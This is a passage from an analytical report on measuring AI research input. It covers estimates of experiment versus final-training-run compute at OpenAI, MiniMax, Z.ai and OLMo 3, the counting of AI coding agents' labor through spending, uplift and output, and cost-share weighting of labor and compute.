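The two subtractions use different kinds of data. Compute bills are in dollars, while estimates for individual models are usually in operations, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

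cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The peak is the highest speed a chip can reach in theory, and utilization is the share of that speed it achieves on useful model calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Suppose a training run takes 2 × 10^25 operations:

1. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour.
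2. The run therefore takes about 14 million chip-hours.
3. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it costs about $28 million.

At 20% utilization, the same run would cost $56 million. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually have lower utilization than final runs. Jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between trials. If experiments take 90% of a lab's R&D compute spending but run at half the utilization of its final runs, they account for only 82% of the operations.

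The formula uses rental prices even for labs that own their chips. Whitfill and Wu argue that in a competitive market the rent on a chip should match the cost of owning it. They acknowledge that Nvidia's dominance makes the market uncompetitive, but note that Epoch AI found fairly similar costs whether it used rental prices or ownership costs.

### OpenAI's compute in 2024

The best-known estimate for a frontier lab is Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the computing it used. The estimate has five steps:

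1. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an amortized cost, meaning that OpenAI spread the expense over "multiple years" in its accounts.
2. Epoch AI assumed that the accounts spread it over two years, so OpenAI really spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024.
3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together to get $5 billion of R&D compute.
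4. Epoch AI then estimated the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The window starts a quarter late because labs finish training a model some time before they release it.
5. These runs cost about $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion, or about 90% of R&D compute, for everything else.

Most of the $500 million comes from a single model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the rental price, the length of the training run and the size of the cluster, which satellite images helped to establish.

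| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low estimate (10th percentile) | High estimate (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Multiplying the middle of each range gives about $390 million. The three low values give $130 million and the three high values give $1.19 billion, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, the 80% range for the total is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

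For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. Some of these estimates span a very wide range. The video model Sora Turbo, for example, may have taken anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Even the top of that range would cost only about $140 million under the assumptions in the earlier example.

The conclusion that most R&D compute went to experiments holds even with large errors in these inputs. Even at $1.19 billion, GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The amortization period matters even less. Final runs would be 12.5% of the total if OpenAI had spent only $1 billion on research compute, and 8% if it had spent $3 billion.

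The bill is less certain, because it comes from documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI checked it against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50%, which is plausible.

OpenAI also spent some of the $4.5 billion on generating training data and training models it never released, not just on trials of new ideas.

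### Filings from MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders know more about their final runs than about OpenAI's.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
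|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

To allow for uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilization and chip prices. They assumed chips reach 15–35% utilization in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20%, but their appendix gives 1–10%. Using the middle of the lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive, which would raise the share spent on final runs.

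MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median estimate of $18 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). That is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the total for R&D compute still includes experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers outside compute services but not research on its own hardware.

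The companies may differ because one behind the frontier can copy methods that already work, so it needs fewer experiments for each model it trains. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to confirm or rule out the explanation, but if it is right, a lab's ratio of experiments to final runs will rise as it catches up.

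### What the developers of OLMo 3 logged

Both of these estimates infer experiment compute from company accounts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures it directly from the chip use that the Allen Institute for AI logged while developing OLMo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a version that reasons at length and a version that answers directly.

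Development and final runs took 8.34 million hours on H100 chips, of which 1.49 million went to final runs. The other 82.2% went to failed runs, comparisons of training data, searches for good settings and ablations, which remove one component of a method to see whether it matters.

| Stage of training | Total chip-hours | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
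| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

Unlike the other estimates, these figures don't need an error range, because the developers knew how many chip-hours they had used. Measuring energy instead of chip-hours gives almost the same share, 80.9%. The remaining uncertainty is about which runs to count as development.

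Development took only about half of the compute for an earlier series of models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. Developers who only pretrain a model go through one major cycle of trials, whereas OLMo 3 needed at least six, and each stage had its own settings and data to test.

The 82.2% is within the 77–90% range that the company accounts imply. This agreement is reassuring because the methods have little in common. However, OLMo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model, and a research institute may experiment more freely than a company with a release deadline.

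### The one-third assumption

None of these estimates provides a long time series. Whitfill and Wu needed one for their four labs and had to build it from a single report by The Information that OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. For each lab and year, they added up the training compute of the lab's notable models and divided by three. If a lab released no major model in a year, they used its training compute from the year before.

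The resulting level of experiment compute is almost certainly much too low. Whitfill and Wu divided model data by three, but those data cover only final training runs, while OpenAI's reported training bill covered far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs, which is 27 times the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu used.

As with an incomplete headcount, the wrong ratio doesn't affect measured growth as long as the true ratio is constant. If the true ratio changes, its growth has to be added:

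growth of experiment compute = growth of final-run compute + growth of the ratio.

In the table, final-run compute grows fourfold every year for two years.

| Ratio at start | Ratio two years later | Yearly growth of experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 4-fold |
| 9 | 9 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 9 | 6.9-fold |
| 9 | 3 | 2.3-fold |

The ratio has probably not been constant. For the Allen Institute's models, it rose from about 1 to 4.6 as the training process became more complicated. At OpenAI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though Epoch AI reports that R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Applying a constant ratio to these two models would lead to the conclusion that OpenAI had cut back on experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, so this case doesn't affect their results, but extending their method to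 later years could lead to the same mistake.

A safer method is to use the growth of total R&D compute as a proxy. Experiments make up most of that compute, so the two usually grow at similar rates. Even if the share of R&D compute spent on final runs fell from 20% to 10% in one year, the growth factor for experiment compute would be only 12.5% larger than the one for R&D compute.

### What counts as an experiment

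Suppose a lab has $1 billion of R&D compute and spends $200 million on one large training run. If the lab releases the model, its measured experiment compute is $800 million. If the lab abandons the model because it disappoints, the figure is $1 billion, or 25% more, although the researchers did the same work. A failed run teaches them something, but probably less than $200 million of well-chosen trials would have. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of such runs on measured growth.

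Compute for generating training data is harder to classify. The OLMo 3 developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer to write and filter training data. They reported these hours separately because the supercomputer's AMD chips are not comparable with H100s. Judging by emissions, which are proportional to energy here, generating the data took slightly more energy than all the final runs combined. Experiments used 81% of the energy if data generation is left out, 84% if it counts as an experiment, and 68% if it counts as part of producing the final models. The last option seems the most sensible for data that went into the released models, because generating it tested no new idea. The same argument applies to training an unreleased large model used only to teach smaller ones.

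Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The model first writes many answers, and a second set of chips then updates it according to how good they were. Writing the answers is technically inference, but it belongs in R&D compute because no customer receives them. Sorting chip-hours by type of calculation could easily put this work in the wrong category. For the larger OLMo 3 reasoning model, writing the answers took 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to that version.

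Reinforcement learning also leaves many chips idle. In OLMo 3, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for new answers. Chip-hours include this waiting time, but a count of operations does not. If engineers cut the idle time from 75% to 50%, those chips would perform twice as many operations at no extra cost. An estimate in operations would show this as growth in compute, although it came from the engineers' work.

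Whether a run is final can also depend on what the developers do with the result. The Allen Institute fine-tuned its larger reasoning model twice, with different settings, and then merged the two versions. Both runs therefore count as final, but if the institute had kept only the better version, the other run would have been an experiment. A small research model also counts as an experiment until the lab decides to publish it. Training such models rarely takes enough compute to matter at a frontier lab, but it could matter a lot at an institute that publishes almost everything.

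### Why spending, chips and operations grow at different speeds

Compute spending has to be corrected for price, as a pay bill does, but also for the speed and utilization of the chips. In continuous rates,

growth of operations = growth of spending − growth of price per chip-hour + growth of speed per chip + growth of utilization.

The growth rates below refer to different parts of this equation, and only one rate covers R&D compute alone. An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing capacity with the same peak speed as one H100.

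| Measure | Period | Yearly multiple | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centers | End of 2023 – end of 2025 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents | End of 2023 – end of 2025 | 4.1 | 1.41 |
| OpenAI's total compute spending | 2025 – 2026 (planned) | 3.1 | 1.14 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute spending | 2024 – 2025 | 1.6–1.8 | 0.47–0.59 |
| Global AI chip capacity | Recent trend | 3.3 | 1.19 |
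| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 2025 | 1.7 | 0.53 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its power use because newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for the 2025 figure is about 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

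Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You and colleagues that global AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Spending on data centers grows much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a 70% rise in spending increases purchased capacity 2.2-fold. The installed stock can grow even faster in its early years, because each year's purchases are large compared with everything bought before.

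Cunningham and colleagues round the global figure to a tripling and use it as the growth rate of experiment compute. This is a rough proxy because the world's AI chips are also used to recommend videos, serve customers and run small companies' models. The five frontier labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's data allow a more direct estimate of growth in R&D compute:

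1. If capacity grew steadily within each year, OpenAI had an average of about 214,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025.
2. R&D took about 74% of its compute spending in 2024 ($5 billion of $6.8 billion) and roughly half in 2025.
3. Applying these shares to the chips gives about 157,000 H100-equivalents for R&D in 2024 and 450,000 in 2025, a 2.9-fold increase.

Given only the uncertainty in OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, growth in its R&D compute could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold. The calculation also assumes that R&D and serving use similar chips. The result is close to the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume, but partly by coincidence, because OpenAI's capacity grew faster than the world's while the share it used for R&D fell. Using its total capacity to measure research would have given 4.2-fold growth.

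Anthropic's accounts have the same limitation. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts the expense for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, compared with $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. This 4.3-fold increase includes the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of customers. Part of it also reflects the higher prices Anthropic paid for about $5 billion of short-term compute.

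Epoch AI reports that the cost of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in 2026. OpenAI plans to roughly triple its compute spending, from $16 billion to $50 billion, but at the higher price this would buy only about 2.4 times as many hours on the same chips. Faster chips should more than make up for the price increase, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing capacity to roughly quadruple again.

Growth at this pace can't continue for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute, and after that their compute couldn't grow much faster than the world's supply of chips.

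### Counting near-frontier experiments

More compute doesn't necessarily let researchers test more ideas, because the models they test ideas on are growing too. Whitfill and Wu therefore propose an alternative unit, the number of experiments a lab can afford at close to the scale of its best models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute.

Training compute here means the compute used for the lab's final runs. The factor x accounts for learning from smaller trials. If a lab uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final run, it can do nine full-scale experiments. If trials at one thousandth of that scale are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the lab can do 9,000 experiments.

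If experiment compute and final-run compute both quadruple every year, the lab has 64 times as much experiment compute after three years, but it can still run only nine full-scale experiments. A better algorithm doesn't change this, because it makes the experiments and the final run more efficient by the same factor. The number of experiments would rise if researchers learned to draw conclusions from smaller trials, but Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant.

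The number of experiments may even have fallen. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If experiment compute grows only 2.9-fold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments falls by 28–42% a year. That number can also jump when a lab chooses a smaller final training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, so the long-run trend in training compute is a better denominator than the latest model's training compute.

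Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe any of this, because they set research compute to one third of training compute. Their number of near-frontier experiments is therefore x/3 for every lab in every year. They warn in a footnote that results based on this unit "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

The better unit depends on how large an experiment has to be. Many innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed only eight H100s, which supports counting raw compute. But some ideas disappoint in large trials, and the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports counting near-frontier experiments.

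The true growth in research input could easily lie between the growth in raw experiment compute and the growth in the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. Suppose the compute needed for a useful experiment rises with the square root of the compute in the final run. If experiment compute and final-run compute both quadruple, the lab can run twice as many useful experiments, even though its raw experiment compute has grown fourfold and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run hasn't changed.

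The amount of experimentation, measured in full-size runs, also differs between stages of training. It can be calculated for OLMo 3 by dividing the development hours for each stage by the hours that stage took in a final run for the larger reasoning model. The developers used enough compute on pretraining experiments for only 2.7 full-size runs, but enough for about 14 of reinforcement learning and nearly 100 of preference optimization. A lab with barely enough compute to repeat its pretraining run may therefore still be able to test dozens of ideas for the later stages at full scale.

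## Counting research done by AI systems

AI agents now do part of this experimental work. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Agents use computing power but receive no salary, so headcounts and payrolls don't include their work.

This omission went from negligible to serious in about a year and a half. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex in April. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher still made only modest use of agents, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Headcount is therefore a reasonable measure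 of research labor up to 2024, a doubtful one for 2025 and a poor one for 2026.

Agents also take over work that people used to do. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If a lab responds by hiring fewer support engineers, its headcount could fall while its research grows. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that headcount could also stay high or rise, because people become more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need them. A rise or fall in headcount is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of how much research AI systems do.

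One can measure the research labor of AI agents by the compute they use, how much they speed up the staff, or what they produce.

### Spending on agents

The compute measure has the best data, though nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of that model, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but it must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. It would have reached 10% by July if it started at 0.1%, but only 1% if it started at 0.01%.

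According to the same announcement, the company's agent tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, grew only about 22-fold. The token figure may include other departments, where use could have grown more slowly, and newer models may need more compute per token.

Data on individual researchers show similar growth. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in its research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Willison (2026) described a chart of the daily cost of the median researcher's agents if they were billed at API prices, which are what outside developers pay. That figure rose from about $50 in April to roughly $600 in late August. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that agent use by OpenAI researchers, valued in the same way, had recently been doubling about monthly.

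| Measure at OpenAI | Period | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding inference as a share of research compute | Six months to July 2026 | 100-fold | 0.9 months |
| Tokens used by agents | Six months to July 2026 | 22-fold | 1.3 months |
| Median use in the research department | November 2025 – June 2026 | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
| Median researcher's daily use at API prices | April – August 2026 | 12-fold | 1.2 months |

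The doubling times agree well, but growth was very uneven. Median daily use stayed at around $150–165 from June into July, then roughly quadrupled by late August, so the estimate depends heavily on which months are included. Willison guesses that use jumped because staff had gained access to a stronger model. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through the data, so the monthly doubling describes only the recent period.

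Turning this into an annual rate would be a mistake, because doubling every month for a year would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day, a 4,096-fold increase.

API prices also differ from what agents cost OpenAI, because the prices include a profit margin. A constant margin doesn't affect measured growth, but a change of model can. OpenAI charges twice as much per token for its largest GPT-5.6 model as for the middle one, so a researcher who switched to the larger model would appear to use twice as much AI labor with the same number of tokens. Part of that increase may be real, since the larger model does better work, but API prices, like researchers' pay, also depend on what the seller can charge.

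### A rough estimate of the cost share

How much agents add to research input depends on their share of research spending as well as on their growth. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share. OpenAI's September report allows a rough estimate for one lab, because it also gives the 90th percentile of daily use, which was more than $7,000:

1. Half of the researchers use at least $600 a day, including a tenth who use at least $7,000. Average use is therefore at least 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day.
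2. The true average is probably much higher. A lognormal distribution, a common shape for lopsided quantities such as income, fits both figures if the average is about $3,800.
3. Suppose 2,000 people work in research, half of OpenAI's estimated staff of 4,000. Over 250 working days, their agents would use $0.5–1.9 billion.
4. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of this goes to R&D, as in 2025, agents account for 2–8% of R&D compute spending.

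If API prices include a 50% profit margin, the share at cost would be 1–4%. Adding researchers' pay to the total hardly changes the share. The number of researchers is a guess, and OpenAI's definition of a researcher includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Still, agents' share of research spending was probably a few percent in August, and it has probably risen since. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November.

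The agents run for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff, but at API prices they cost between half and twice as much. This assumes that a researcher earns $500,000 a year, or $2,000 per working day. Hours are a weaker measure than dollars. An agent that waits all night for an experiment to finish adds many hours but does little work, and four agents that try the same fix add four times as many hours as one.

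### Turning compute into labor

A given amount of inference compute does more research when the model is better. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with a simple formula:

AI labor = K · C^γ

K is the inference compute that research agents use, and C is the capability of the model. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much improving the model adds compared with running more copies of it. If γ = 0, a better model adds nothing, and if γ = 1, doubling C adds as much as doubling the number of agents.

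The value of γ depends on how one measures capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks, and define capability as C = e^index, so each extra point multiplies C by 2.72. On this scale, they infer a γ of about 0.15–0.3 from earlier research on the tradeoff between training and inference. One extra point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, is therefore equivalent to 16–35% more inference compute.

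This range becomes very wide for larger improvements. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code. According to the formula, a unit of compute spent on Opus 4.8 does between 11 and 120 times as much research as a unit spent on the older model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the evidence behind γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models. A constant γ also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one, which is doubtful for research because a thousand agents that can't understand a bug may never fix it.

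In continuous rates, AI labor grows at the growth rate of K plus γ times the index points gained in a year. Its contribution to growth in total research input is this rate multiplied by AI labor's cost share, as in the cost-share index that combines labor and compute. Suppose inference compute for agents grows 20-fold in a year, which is a continuous rate of ln(20) = 3.00 and much slower than OpenAI's recent pace. The last column assumes that models also gain 10 index points that year.

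| Agents' share of research spending | Added to input growth by more inference | Added by better models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.08–0.15 |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.23–0.45 |

If AI labor has a 1% share, one can safely ignore it, even though it grows 20-fold. At a 15% share, the extra inference alone adds as much to input growth as a 57% increase in every input would.

Agents' share of spending won't stay constant when spending on them grows this fast. If they start with 1% of spending, and spending on them rises 20-fold a year while all other spending triples, they will account for 6% after one year and 31% after two. An estimate that uses a share even a year old could therefore miss most of the effect.

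The unit for K also matters, because a series measured in chip operations would not capture growth in the amount of agent work each operation supports. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computation supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Asking staff how much faster they work

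Measuring uplift, the factor by which AI makes people more productive, avoids the need to know K or γ. If a lab has L researchers and the uplift is u, its labor input is L · u, which grows at the sum of the growth rates of L and u.

The available figures are mostly self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of roughly 4 times, according to the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. The two surveys covered different people, so the difference between their results isn't a growth rate.

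An uplift of 4 means that labor is four times what it would be without AI, not that it quadruples every year. Only the change in uplift adds to growth. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 in a year, the growth rate of labor is higher by ln(2 / 1.5) = 0.29.

Self-reports may be unreliable for several reasons. A randomized trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive, although many people at the time believed the tools helped. Chan and colleagues note that people may overestimate the benefit of a new tool at first and underestimate it once they are used to the tool. People may also stop mentioning a task that AI has fully taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

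Respondents can also mistake the speedup on one task for the speedup on their whole job. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast. The week's work then takes 60% + 10% = 70% of the time it used to take, so the engineer is 1.43 times as productive overall. If asked how much faster their coding is, the engineer would correctly answer 4, but L · u should use 1.43. Some of the coding may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do without an agent, and such work adds less than one would expect from the hours it takes.

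Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. Spread over the 16 index points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would mean a 9% gain per point. The spending method gives γ times the cost share, which is at most 4.5% per point even at a 15% share. Part of the gap is probably exaggeration, but the methods also measure different things. The survey figure covers people's own work, which is only one part of research input, and it includes the effect of running many more agents as well as better ones.

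Trials that assign AI tools at random would be better than surveys, but they are expensive and their results go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same research tasks. To track growth, a lab would have to repeat the comparison with people of similar skill each time, because the result depends on their skill.

### Counting what agents produce

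Merged code is the easiest output to count. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over two years, that means the figure nearly tripled each year.

Counting lines of code has the same weakness as counting papers, because AI can produce more of them without doing more research. An agent may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50, and a busy reviewer may accept them. Some of the most important changes for software efficiency take only a few lines.

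The share of code that AI writes is even less useful. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reports a typical figure. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 while an agent writes the other 80, or still write 100 while an agent adds 400. AI writes 80% of the code either way, but total output stays the same in the first case and rises fivefold in the second.

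Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting code does. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but adds that its compute has also grown a lot since 2025. Some of the increase is therefore due to growth in experiment compute and would have happened without agents.

Completed tasks are probably the best of the output measures. One could multiply the number of tasks that researchers give to agents by the time each would take a person, and then by the success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates without human help:

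| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If researchers gave agents 100 three-hour tasks in each month, the agents did 69 hours of human-equivalent work in March and 138 in October. This measure captures improvements in quality that a token count misses. However, OpenAI estimates both the difficulty and the outcome of tasks, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which can hold the success rate down even as agents do more. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

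### Counting the same work twice

These measures overlap, so adding them together can easily overstate research input. The most likely mistake is adding a separate measure of the agents' work to R&D compute, which already includes their inference.

Suppose a lab's spending on R&D compute rises from $5 billion to $10 billion in a year, and the part spent on running AI agents rises from $0.1 billion to $2 billion. Spending on the rest of the compute then rises from $4.9 billion to $8 billion, or 1.6-fold. Counting both a doubling of R&D compute and a 20-fold increase in AI labor would count the extra $1.9 billion twice. To avoid this, the agents' inference has to be subtracted from R&D compute if it is counted as AI labor.

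Uplift and spending also measure the same work, so one can multiply staff by their uplift or count AI labor separately, but doing both counts the agents' work twice. If agents make 100 researchers twice as productive, the lab has the equivalent of 200 researchers. Adding the agents as another 100 workers would bring the total to 300, although the lab gets no more done.

Better models have higher API prices, so K measured in dollars at those prices already includes part of the improvement in C. Multiplying it by C^γ would count that part again. The formula therefore works best with K in units of computation, or in dollars corrected for price.

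### What labs could report

Labs already have most of the data that would settle these questions. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and rate how easy each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to disclose. The metrics below are the most directly relevant to research input.

| Metric | What it would add | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
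| Compute by use, including internal inference | K, separate from experiment compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | The split between people and machines | High | Moderate |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Human labor | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people still do | Moderate | Low to moderate |
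| Staff surveys | Self-reported uplift | High | Low |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Measured uplift | Moderate | Low to moderate |

The most useful metric, how a lab divides its compute, is also the most sensitive because it shows competitors what the lab is working on. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect it in confidence and possibly publish totals for the whole industry. The surveys that labs would most readily publish are the least reliable.

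Compute's share of R&D spending is easy to calculate but hard to interpret on its own. It rises when agents replace people, but also when a lab trains a larger model or chips become more expensive. Separating internal inference from training compute would remove most of this ambiguity.

AI companies have begun to report some data. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has published figures on staff productivity, AI's role in its development work and the resources its agents use. OpenAI has sorted its agents' tokens by type of research work, using Epoch AI's classification. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the tokens, so people still do most of the planning.

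An index of research input would require a lab to publish only its yearly spending on research staff, experiments and research agents, and the price of each. Outsiders would have to trust these numbers. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organizations check the data or collect it themselves.

### Returns estimates that leave out AI labor

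Leaving out AI labor understates the growth of research input and so overstates the returns to research, r. If software efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple in a year, each has a log growth rate of ln 3 = 1.10, and r without AI labor is 1.10 / 1.10 = 1. If AI agents have a 15% cost share and their inference grows 20-fold, the log growth rate of input is 0.85 × 1.10 + 0.15 × ln 20 = 1.38, and r falls to 0.79. With a 1% cost share, r would be 0.98.

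Leaving out AI labor hardly affects estimates that end in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues omit it from their own calculation partly because their figure for software progress dates from that year. If agents speed up software progress in 2026, anyone who divides the new rate by growth in staff and experiments alone will credit people and chips with gains that agents helped to produce.

Correcting the input can also make the estimate of r too low, because the ratio is accurate only when growth is steady. A sudden jump in AI labor raises input growth immediately, but the growth rate of efficiency takes time to respond. For 2026, when agent use at OpenAI quadrupled within weeks, the true value of r is probably above the corrected ratio and below the uncorrected one.

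## Combining labor and compute in one index

Researchers, chips and AI agents are measured in different units, so a lab's research input can't be calculated by adding them up. An index can average their growth rates instead, but the result depends on each input's weight. If a lab's staff doubles in a year while its experiment compute triples, its research input has grown between twofold and threefold.

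Each input should be weighted by its elasticity, the percentage by which total research input rises when a lab has 1% more of that input and the same amount of everything else. Nobody has measured these elasticities well for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues infer them from how labs divide their spending.

### Why cost shares can serve as weights

Suppose a lab spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on compute, and has chosen the mix that produces its research at the lowest cost.

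1. The last dollar spent on staff must add as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the lab could move money from one to the other and get the same research for less.
2. One percent more compute costs $7 million and one percent more staff costs $3 million. Each extra dollar adds the same amount of research, so the extra compute adds 7/3 times as much as the extra staff.
3. If 1% more of both inputs adds 1% to research input, compute contributes 0.7% and staff 0.3%, the same as their shares of spending.

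Step 3 assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles research input. This assumption loses no generality, because research input has no natural unit. If doubling both staff and chips yields fewer than twice as many improvements, the exponent λ in the Jones law accounts for the difference.

The growth of research input is then a weighted average:

g_I = Σ (cost share of input × growth of input)

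(Cunningham and colleagues write g_I as g_R.) In the example, staff doubles and compute triples, so g_I = 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 1.10 = 0.98, or 2.7-fold growth. Inference for AI agents would be a third term, which one can omit for years before 2025.

### Deflating total spending

Cunningham and colleagues also derive the same growth rate from total spending. The growth of spending on an input is the growth of its price plus the growth of its quantity, so

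g_I = growth of total spending − Σ (cost share of input × growth of its price).

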